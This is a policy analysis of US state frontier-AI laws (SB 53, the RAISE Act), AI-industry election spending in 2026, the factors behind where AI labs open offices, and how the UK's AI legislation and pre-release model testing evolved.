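A year later he signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which also singles out the largest models, so that objection can't have been decisive by itself. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in its requirements for developers. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no outside audits. A July 2025 draft would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that provision in September.

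The companies got the lighter duties they had wanted. But Newsom had also asked a group of academics for advice after the veto, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. The report gave him a reason other than lobbying to accept a disclosure law.

OpenAI made a smaller request in August 2025, asking Newsom to treat companies that had already accepted similar federal or European rules as complying with California's. The final law, SB 53, allows something similar only for incident reports, and only if the state approves a federal rule as a substitute. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

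### New York's version

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. The table compares both versions with the Californian bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for who is covered | Models costing over \$100m to train | Frontier developers with over \$500m in revenue | Developers that had spent over \$100m on computing power for training | Frontier developers with over \$500m in revenue |
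| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | \$1m | \$10m | \$1m |
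| Start | January 2025 | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |

The maximum fines shrank the most. For a first violation by a developer that used \$500 million of computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to \$50 million if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The first RAISE Act would have allowed up to \$10 million, and the two laws that survived allow up to \$1 million.

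New York also delayed the Act, which under the original text would have applied from about March 2026, giving developers roughly nine more months. In the long run, the delay will matter less than the loss of the ban on dangerous releases.

Leading the Future, the election fund backed by AI investors, opposed Bores's original proposal but accepted the modified one, as Brown and colleagues report. The amendments clearly moved the law towards what the industry wanted. Hochul said New York should match California, which also addressed the companies' complaint about following different rules in every state. She may also have wanted a law that was easier to defend, since Trump had signed his order against state laws only about a week earlier. None of these explanations accounts for the whole text, because New York kept its 72-hour deadline instead of copying California's 15 days and broadened the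 law by lowering the number of casualties needed for an event to count as a catastrophe.

These two laws affect the whole country. A developer normally trains one model for all its American customers, so the safety plan it publishes for California describes the same system that people use in Ohio. Congress has also drawn on the state laws. The FRONTIER Act includes much the same requirements for reports and risk plans, along with the independent audits that California dropped. A company that gets a duty removed from a state bill may influence the national rule, but Congress can put the duty back, as the audits show. Federal pre-emption could then replace the state laws. Brown and colleagues note that Trump's framework would nullify laws like the RAISE Act.

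### What the election money bought

Companies and their investors also tried to change who would write the federal law. The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it \$25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

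Anthropic gave \$20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another \$20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. The non-profit is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios (2026). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group can respond to a restricted gift by moving its other money. For example, a group might have \$40 million from other donors and plan to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it \$20 million for education only, the group can move all of the other donors' money into elections, which doubles its election spending without using the company's money. The group might equally spend the gift on extra education, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened. Amodei also gave the network \$1 million himself, according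 to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The side that wanted more regulation spent more. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts direct spending by AI-focused super PACs at \$44.4 million for groups that want safeguards or oppose the industry, and \$27.9 million for Leading the Future's side. As of February, Leading the Future planned to spend \$125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges \$20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It finished with just over \$20 million in the bank.

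Neither side's results reveal much about the effect of its money. Leading the Future spent about \$10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had already built an impressive record this way. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, an overall success rate of 91%. The 74 safe races would probably have ended the same way without Fairshake's money.

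Leading the Future lost the one competitive general-election race it entered, the Senate contest in South Carolina. Groups linked to it spent \$4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But Republicans lost Senate seats all over the country that night, including in Kansas, so Graham might have lost anyway. Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six of its races (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). But it mostly opposed Republicans, so it would have done well in November however it spent its money.

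### Why Alex Bores's defeat proves little

The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Sledge found that the two networks spent \$50.7 million on the year's primaries, \$21.3 million of it on Bores. Leading the Future attacked him for his work on the RAISE Act. He lost in June to Micah Lasher.

Bores's loss does not clearly show that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it, because the side that spent less got the result it wanted. Leading the Future spent about \$8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about \$15 million for him, according to Stan. The pro-Bores money may even have hurt him. His opponents called him a pawn in a corporate battle, and Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told voters that Bores was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

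The result also changed little about the politics of AI in that seat, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues before the vote that his side would win either way. If Lasher votes on AI as Bores would have, Leading the Future's \$8.1 million did not influence federal law through this seat, even if it decided the election.

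The money could still deter other politicians from regulating AI, as Bores warned it would. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who do so as one of the super PACs' aims. Deterrence depends on whether politicians believe the money can defeat them, which may have little to do with whether it can. It is hard to measure because its effect would be bills that nobody introduces. The deterrent was at least incomplete, since six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, with its audits, one month after Bores lost. It is probably weaker after November. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less.

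### Does Anthropic want safety or an advantage?

According to Gage, Leading the Future's network holds that regulation protects established companies and helps China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar argument against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. During the Bores campaign, Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress.

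Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, which are among its most important customers, and that SB 53 spares companies with less than \$500 million in revenue. The law exempts these companies from its main duties, but those that train a frontier model must still publish a short report and disclose incidents. Carson disputed that Public First was Anthropic's tool, saying it had raised \$30 million from non-profits before Anthropic gave anything.

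Anthropic says it donates because of the risks of AI. Early in 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company at first gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders, and says that less careful people could use such a model to attack hospitals or the power grid. It now considers transparency laws insufficient and wants independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

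Sacks's version of the accusation, that Anthropic wants rules that keep start-ups out, fits the record badly. A company with that aim would oppose exemptions for small competitors, but Anthropic endorsed a law that includes one. Anthropic also weakened SB 1047.

It is harder to dismiss the argument that Anthropic's proposals would give it an advantage over its main rivals, OpenAI, Google and Meta, because none of the exemptions help them. A rule that requires what Anthropic already does would cost it little and might cost a less cautious rival a lot. Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, and both would hold back its Chinese competitors. These policies could benefit both national security and Anthropic. But a power to block dangerous models would threaten Anthropic as much as anyone, because it builds some of the most capable models. I would expect a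 company that cared only about its competitive position to ask for something less risky to itself.

The same suspicion applies to its opponents. Leading the Future says that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead, and wanting one national rule instead of fifty is reasonable. A single rule would also save its donors' companies money, and until Congress acts, blocking the states leaves no rule at all. Both sides' positions serve their own interests, so self-interest can't show that either is insincere. Checking whether each side's claims to officials are true is a more useful way to judge undue influence.

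### What else could explain the outcome

Trump and the largest technology companies asked a Republican Congress for pre-emption and repeatedly failed to get it. This is not what past research would suggest, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that an administration's position predicts policy change much better than money does. Trump's support made the most difference to the executive order, which he could sign without Congress. He may well have signed it without any lobbying, but his own view is hard to separate from the industry's because Sacks, who helped shape the policy, was a technology investor.

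Both camps appeal to competition with China, so it explains less of their disagreement than its prominence suggests. Leading the Future's side uses it to argue against a patchwork of state laws, while Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls. It probably helped keep proposals to stop AI development out of the mainstream, but it doesn't favour either camp's view of pre-emption.

Public opinion fits the growing list of duties better. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and that local voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. In one poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim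 doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local contests. People who live near a data centre may care about their electricity bills and not about audits of frontier models, but the industry's losses in the ballot measures give members of Congress less reason to do it favours.

The incidents with AI agents in summer 2026 can't explain why federal proposals began to include duties, because Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed audits in early June. They are a more plausible explanation for the power to block unsafe models in the Senate draft that Stan described in September. But Anthropic had publicly asked for a similar power on 21 July, so the order of events is consistent with either the incidents or Anthropic's request as the cause. To separate the two, a researcher would need to know when the senators first put the power into their draft and what they had read or heard by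 then.

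## Why AI labs open research offices where they do

A government that softens its AI rules to attract research labs assumes that companies care about those rules when deciding where to put their researchers. If companies mostly care about other things, the government weakens its rules for little in return, and a company's threat to move a lab over regulation is less credible than it sounds.

### Four kinds of presence

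Companies use the words "office" and "lab" for very different sites, and each kind depends on different local conditions.

| Kind of presence | What it needs most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | People who can do the work and want to live there | Anthropic in Zurich |
| Sales and customer support | Customers nearby | Anthropic in Paris and Munich |
| Legal and policy staff | Easy contact with a regulator or government | OpenAI in Dublin |
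| Data centres | Cheap and reliable power, land and permits | The site in West Virginia where Anthropic is renting computing power |

An AI company's research offices and data centers don't have to be in the same country. Anthropic has agreed to pay \$45 billion over six years for computing power from a British company, but the computers are in West Virginia, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs \$45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. A researcher in London can run experiments on those computers over the internet, so local electricity prices hardly affect where a company puts its researchers.

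In April 2026, OpenAI showed how separate decisions about data centres and offices are. On 9 April it paused Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project, and said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). British energy prices and AI rules had not changed when, the following week, it announced its first permanent London office, with room for 544 people (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*).

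Most large offices mix several kinds of staff, so the number of desks is a poor measure of how much research an office does. Anthropic had just over 200 people in London in April, of whom 60 were AI researchers, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). If it filled its new 800-person office in the same proportions, about 240 would be researchers. OpenAI also had around 200 people in London, but only about 30 researchers in February, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Engineers who help build the models also contribute to research, so the real research shares are probably somewhat higher.

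### Researchers, universities and rival labs

Economists usually study these decisions by treating each new research site as a choice from a list of regions. Each region gets a score $V$ based on characteristics such as the education of its workforce. The chance that a company picks region $j$ is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

and the economists look for the weights on each characteristic that best fit the choices companies made.

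*What Determines the Location Choice of R&D Activities by Multinational Firms?* (Siedschlag, Smith and colleagues, 2013) analysed 446 decisions to place research and development in the EU between 1999 and 2006. Companies were more likely to choose regions with skilled workers, strong local research, nearby centres of research excellence and other foreign companies' research sites. Being near a centre of excellence mattered more to North American companies than to European ones, and most frontier AI developers are American.

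Strong university research may be especially important to AI labs when they choose where to open research offices. *Scientific research, firm heterogeneity, and foreign R&D locations of multinational firms* covers 277 new research activities in 40 countries. Strong university research attracted companies whose own work was closely tied to science, but had no significant effect on the rest. Frontier developers probably belong to the first group, since they hire many people with doctorates and publish scientific papers.

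The same study found that scientific research by companies already in the host country had no systematic effect. The European finding about other foreign research sites may differ because it concerns regions, where people can change jobs without moving house, rather than whole countries.

Existing AI labs clearly matter to where new offices open, because newcomers hire from them. Google DeepMind has about 2,000 staff in Britain, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has said that OpenAI hired directly from it, according to Built In's *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*. In Zurich, the hires may have determined the location. OpenAI opened there with three researchers from Google DeepMind, according to heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. Anthropic also chose a Google DeepMind researcher, Neil Houlsby, to run its Zurich office, according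 to Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic appoints leading AI researcher Neil Houlsby*.

A government can't produce a lab like DeepMind in the year it might take to change a rule. The formula above shows why this limits what concessions can achieve. Suppose four cities score 2, 1, 1 and −2. The first has a 57% chance of getting the lab, the next two have 21% each, and the last has 1%. A tax break or lighter rule that added half a point to a city's score would raise the chance of one of the middle cities from 21% to 30%, but that of the last city only from 1.0% to 1.7%.

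These studies don't estimate the effect of AI regulation. The European decisions date from before 2007, when no country had an AI law, and there are still too few frontier labs to estimate that effect reliably. The estimates for talent also have a weakness, because skilled people move to places where companies already do research.

### Visas, customers and tax

There is good evidence that limits on skilled immigration move research jobs abroad. The United States limits H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) linked visa records to data on American multinationals' foreign operations. Companies that faced tighter limits hired more people abroad, especially for jobs that involved a lot of research. Two different research designs gave this result, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for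 Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring*. The American Bazaar reports that companies added 0.3 foreign jobs on average for every position left unfilled, or about 30 for every 100.

Most of the jobs that moved in Glennon's study went to China, India and Canada, not to Britain or Switzerland, and top AI researchers can often get other American visas. Still, an office in London lets a developer employ someone who can't or won't move to California. The jobs in the study moved because of a law in the companies' home country, and the countries that gained them didn't have to loosen their own rules.

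Customers explain a lot of the recent hiring abroad, though they're a better explanation for sales staff than for researchers. Anthropic plans to triple its international workforce to meet demand for its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026). Governments can be customers too. Cohere, a Canadian developer, expanded in London because of growing interest from government and business, and it already sells to the British ministry responsible for AI, as Young (2026) reports in *Cohere Triples London Office in UK Sovereign AI Push*. (The new office has three times the floor space but room for only 100 people, against roughly 80 now, which is a good reason not to measure growth in square feet.)

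The influence of tax is harder to judge. When OpenAI opened in Dublin in 2023, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that tax had played no role because the company wasn't profitable, as Tong (2023) reported in *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with nine job listings*. His explanation is only partly convincing, because a company that expects profits later has reason to care about future tax rates, and both Ireland and Britain pay research tax credits in cash to loss-making companies.

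Daniel Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) found that American states' research tax credits raised research spending in the states that offered them, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. Tax credits can therefore move research between otherwise similar places. They would probably do much less to draw research to a city that has few AI researchers.

### Does a government testing body attract labs?

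A developer might want its researchers close to the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement with the British government that included sharing more technical information with the institute. OpenAI (2025) also announced then that it intended to expand in Britain.

But a company can send a model to a testing body from anywhere, and having an office nearby doesn't oblige it to send one. In September 2026, five months after announcing a much larger London office, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The institute may still add to London's appeal by bringing more people who work on AI safety to the city, but there is little sign that it determines where labs open offices.

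### London's boom

AI companies leased more than 700,000 square feet of London offices in the first half of 2026 (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*). Anthropic took about 158,500 square feet and OpenAI about 95,500, together roughly a third of the total. London has attracted 86 AI investment projects from abroad since 2025, compared with 28 for Paris, which came second in Europe.

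The companies mostly cited talent to explain their choice. OpenAI (2023) praised London's culture and "exceptional talent pool" when it chose the city for its first foreign office. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that Chen cited talent, universities and scientific institutions in February 2026, when OpenAI said that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Anthropic's Pip White gave a similar reason for the 800-person office, but also mentioned businesses and institutions that "understand what's at stake with AI safety" (Quinn, *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*).

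Explaining why US AI companies are coming to London, a property developer's head of campuses told CNBC that "it's all about talent" (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). He had offices to let and so was not a neutral source, but the hiring from Google DeepMind supports his claim.

Constantin gives London leasing totals of 130,000 square feet for 2024, 211,000 for 2025 and 565,000 for the first four months of 2026. The most likely explanation is that AI developers had far more revenue and customers than before, and expanded in a city where they already knew they could hire. Talent can't explain the timing, because London had plenty of AI researchers in 2024 too. Regulation can't easily explain it either, since Britain had no dedicated AI law in 2024 and still has none.

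### The British offer to Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its chatbot Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department ended its contract and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though a court temporarily blocked the label, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. British officials responded by drawing up proposals that ranged from a bigger London office to a dual stock listing in London and New York, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to Dario Amodei to promise a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Khan's phrase hints at light regulation, but the reported proposals included no changes to AI rules.

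Quinn wrote that Anthropic's lease showed the government's efforts were paying off. The order of events is less encouraging for the government.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Anthropic plans more than 100 new jobs in London and Dublin |
| December 2025 | Anthropic looks for more office space in Dublin |
| February 2026 | OpenAI announces its London research hub; President Trump attacks Anthropic over the military dispute |
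| March 2026 | Khan writes to Amodei |
| Early April 2026 | The press reports the British proposals |
| Mid-April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announce larger London offices within days of each other |
| Late May 2026 | Date by which officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei |

Anthropic announced the office more than a month before the planned presentation. Finding and negotiating a building for 800 people usually takes months, so the company had probably started looking before the press reports, and perhaps before its dispute with the Defense Department. It was already growing in Europe. UKTN's *Anthropic expands London team in European push* (2025) describes the earlier hiring, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reports the search in Dublin. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also expanded in London.

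British officials may still have influenced Anthropic's decision. They may have spoken to the company privately long before the planned presentation, and their interest could have persuaded it to take a larger building. The dispute might also have made Anthropic want more staff outside the United States, even if Britain had offered nothing. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know when Anthropic began looking for a London building and how big a building it wanted before the end of February. Anthropic's April announcement was only about the office. A dual listing would have been better evidence that the offer worked, because Anthropic had obvious business reasons to want a bigger office and fewer to list its shares in London.

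### Zurich, Dublin and Singapore

Developers have put quite different work in other cities, and the reasons they give vary with the work.

| City | Company | Main work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Anthropic | Research, especially on models that handle images as well as text | A leading centre of AI research |
| Dublin | OpenAI | At first operations, trust and safety, sales, security and legal work | Experienced technology workers; access to European regulators and customers |
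| Dublin | Anthropic | Engineering, sales, finance, legal and operations | Demand from European businesses; talent |
| Singapore | OpenAI | Engineers who help customers use existing models | Technical talent, trusted institutions and national ambition in AI |

Anthropic's Zurich office is the clearest example of a research office. The company calls it "research-focused" and lists it separately from its hiring in Dublin and London. Its Paris and Munich offices are for commercial growth, policy work and partnerships, according to Anthropic's *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence*.

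In Dublin, OpenAI started with nine job openings, and Kwon said that the office would not be its European headquarters, though the company now calls it that. OpenAI employs more than 120 people in Ireland and plans to hire 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). Engineers at the announced "applied AI lab" will help customers build on OpenAI's existing models rather than do research.

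Anthropic said it was adding 200 jobs in Dublin mainly because of customer demand. Its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown elevenfold in a year, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026).

Dublin also gives OpenAI a legal advantage. Under EU privacy law, a company with its main European establishment in Ireland deals mostly with the Irish data regulator. That regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its single EU establishment in February 2024. In March 2026 a court in Rome cancelled a €15 million Italian fine against OpenAI and held that the Italian regulator had lost its authority once the Irish one took over. The office's location therefore changed who could enforce the rule, but not the rule itself. To keep this status, the Irish office has to make real decisions about personal data, so OpenAI has a reason to put privacy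 staff there. It has no similar reason to put researchers there, because the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act wherever in the Union a developer has its staff.

Singapore's government has been closely involved in the companies' plans. OpenAI announced its lab there as part of a partnership with the digital ministry, committing more than S\$300 million (about US\$235 million) and promising over 200 technical jobs (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic opened an office in October 2026 and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026), but Anthropic gave no headcount. The government is also an important user of Anthropic's products, with more than 1,500 engineers at the state technology agency using its coding tool.

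Policy staff in Singapore may spend much of their time on other countries' rules. OpenAI's policy chief there dealt with governments in Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). Counting policy jobs by city would therefore overestimate how much of OpenAI's lobbying was aimed at Singapore.

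### How much does regulation matter?

Companies' statements about regulation are weak evidence, because they have reasons to exaggerate in both directions. A company that has just opened an office wants good relations with its host, and perhaps government contracts, so it has reason to praise the country. If it wants a rule changed, it has reason to say that the rule is driving investment away. Within a week in April 2026, OpenAI blamed regulation for its decision to pause its British data centre and then promised a "long-term commitment" to the country.

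OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* points to copyright. That is plausible, since a company may be able to avoid a country's copyright rules by training elsewhere. But OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans ahead of a public listing, so it had a reason to postpone an expensive project whatever the rules were. Blaming regulation put pressure on the British government, which admitting to a tight budget would not have done.

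Host governments and promotion agencies have their own reasons to credit local policies when an AI lab opens an office. When Anthropic expanded in Dublin, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, listed a "pro-innovation policy environment" among the country's attractions, while Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, talked about customers and talent. In *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, the local promotion agency, Greater Zurich Area, advertises the city's "regulatory clarity", while Anthropic's chief scientist mentioned only the quality of the research there.

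Companies' actions are more informative. Regulation matters a great deal for where they put their legal headquarters, as the Italian fine shows, and plausibly for where they build data centres. It seems to matter little for research offices compared with talent and existing labs.

Avoiding the AI Act is probably not the main reason American developers have built up research in London and Zurich, although the two European cities where they have most clearly done so are both outside the EU. Moving researchers to London wouldn't free a developer that sells in the EU from the Act's main duties. Google was also doing AI research in both cities years before the EU proposed the law, and newcomers have hired heavily from Google. Rules could still tip a close decision, such as one between London and Paris for a team that could work in either.

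## Whether a lab's presence changes a country's rules

Britain is the best place to test whether hosting AI labs softens a country's rules. It has more frontier AI researchers than anywhere else in Europe, and its government has changed its mind about an AI law several times since 2023. Google DeepMind was in London throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic had modest offices there before announcing much larger ones in April 2026.

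### The bill that never came

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, each within its own field, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. That November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The same month, an official admitted that the government had no plans for an AI law, according to Research Professional News' *Government official admits there will be no AI bill*.

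Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* points out that these rules were far narrower than the EU's AI Act. The planned bill, which ministers have never introduced, would have made developers submit their models to the institute for testing.

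| Date | Government position | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Legislate for developers of the most powerful models | A new promise |
| Early 2025 | Wait until at least the summer | Timing |
| April 2025 | Concentrate on AI more advanced than any that yet existed | Content |
| June 2025 | Wait at least another year for a wider bill that includes copyright | Both |
| May 2026 | No AI bill in the King's Speech, which lists planned laws | Timing |
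| November 2026 | Agree international principles first | Timing, with no new date |
| December 2026 | Testing before release should not become a legal duty | Content |

The April 2025 change came from the science minister, Patrick Vallance (Hersey, *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, 2025). Tech Monitor described the longer postponement that June. Ministers kept promising a law for a while. In July 2025 one told an MP that legislation would come (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but by November another would not confirm any timing (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the bill was conspicuously absent from the 2026 King's Speech.

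The first postponement did not change the plan, but nearly two years later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected its central duty. He said compulsory independent testing before release would be counter-productive, Constantin reports. He may have objected only to requiring tests for every release, because a clause ministers have proposed for the cyber security bill would let them require model testing. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has not ruled out a separate AI law. According to Business Quarter, he told MPs in November that international principles should come first and admitted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI.

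### Which explanation fits the dates

Press reports from early 2025 gave two reasons for the first delay. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed it to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* added that ministers did not want to discourage AI investment, particularly by American technology companies. Both reasons may well be true, but the evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because the reports relied on anonymous Labour sources and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* attributes its account to an article in The Guardian.

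Growth policy had also changed. In January 2025 the government endorsed all 50 recommendations of technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford's plan for using AI to support the economy. The plan suggested a more centralised system of AI regulation if existing regulators failed to promote innovation, according to Out-Law's *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*.

The labs' existing offices explain very little of this. Google DeepMind had a large London workforce when the Conservatives rejected a law, when Labour promised one and when Labour postponed it, so its presence cannot by itself account for the changes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's large expansions came more than a year after the first delay. The investment ministers still hoped for is a more plausible explanation, and it fits Hirschman's argument that a company has most power while it can still go elsewhere. But that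 investment included data centres and ordinary technology jobs, so any effect it had can't be attributed to research labs alone.

Alignment with Washington explains British policy well in early 2025 but less well in late 2026. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in frontier AI, and hours later Burnham said there that he wanted a single set of global standards for it, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A prime minister who simply wanted to please Trump would not have given that speech. A speech doesn't bind American companies, though, and the White House might object much more strongly to a British law that did.

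That autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave another reason. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer quoted there thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work mainly risks being sued by the owners. Narayan's argument also misses most of the problem, because British people and companies use models trained abroad.

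Office growth should have affected copyright rules the most, because copyright law applies where the copying happens. In December 2024 UK ministers proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, publishers and film-makers fought the proposal, and nearly two years later Narayan still described the existing law as an obstacle. London's labs had grown a great deal by then, but London also has a large music and publishing industry.

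By December 2026 the government's main stated worry was about models rather than offices. Reynolds feared losing the newest models, and officials feared that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American tools. These fears don't depend on the size of Anthropic's London office, and a country with no AI researchers could share them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain, an argument that doesn't depend on the office's size either.

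### Agreements, credits and former politicians

Labs with staff in Britain have become the government's suppliers and partners. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the government in February 2025, as did OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These agreements cover public services, research and safety work, but none sets out what an AI law should contain.

The sums have grown since. In October 2026 the government announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*). The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, because companies value credits at the price they charge, not at what it costs to run the models. The credits could still make British scientists dependent on two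 suppliers. In July a committee of MPs had warned that the government lacked a framework for technology partnerships, and that recent American restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off (MLex).

The companies have also hired well-known politicians. Anthropic made Sunak a senior adviser in 2025 (TechForge, 2026). He founded the government's testing body, which tests Anthropic's models. George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its partnerships with governments. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, worked for Meta from 2018 until early 2025.

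Sunak and Osborne cannot have caused the first delay to the AI bill, because both started working for the companies months later. Official advice also barred Sunak from lobbying the British government for two years after he left office, until July 2026. Both men are Conservatives, and Labour has governed since 2024. American research suggests that politicians mostly deal with lobbyists from their own party, so the two may be more useful for their knowledge of government or their contacts in other countries than for their contacts in the current cabinet.

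### Access to unreleased models

A lab's office in a country might affect government testing of its models more than it affects legislation. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind, the only leading lab based in London, was also the only one to have given the UK's AI Safety Institute anything close to access to its models before release. The next month MPs asked the government to name any developers that had refused such access, in breach of their agreement at Bletchley Park (WiredGov).

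The pattern ended later in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test models before release while their London offices were still small. Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model in March 2025. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, all by voluntary agreement (Parallel Parliament).

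In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not share its Mythos model. When Anthropic refused to submit a model that month, it was doing what its own government had asked. Narayan reportedly lobbied for a reversal, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would keep its access. He told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

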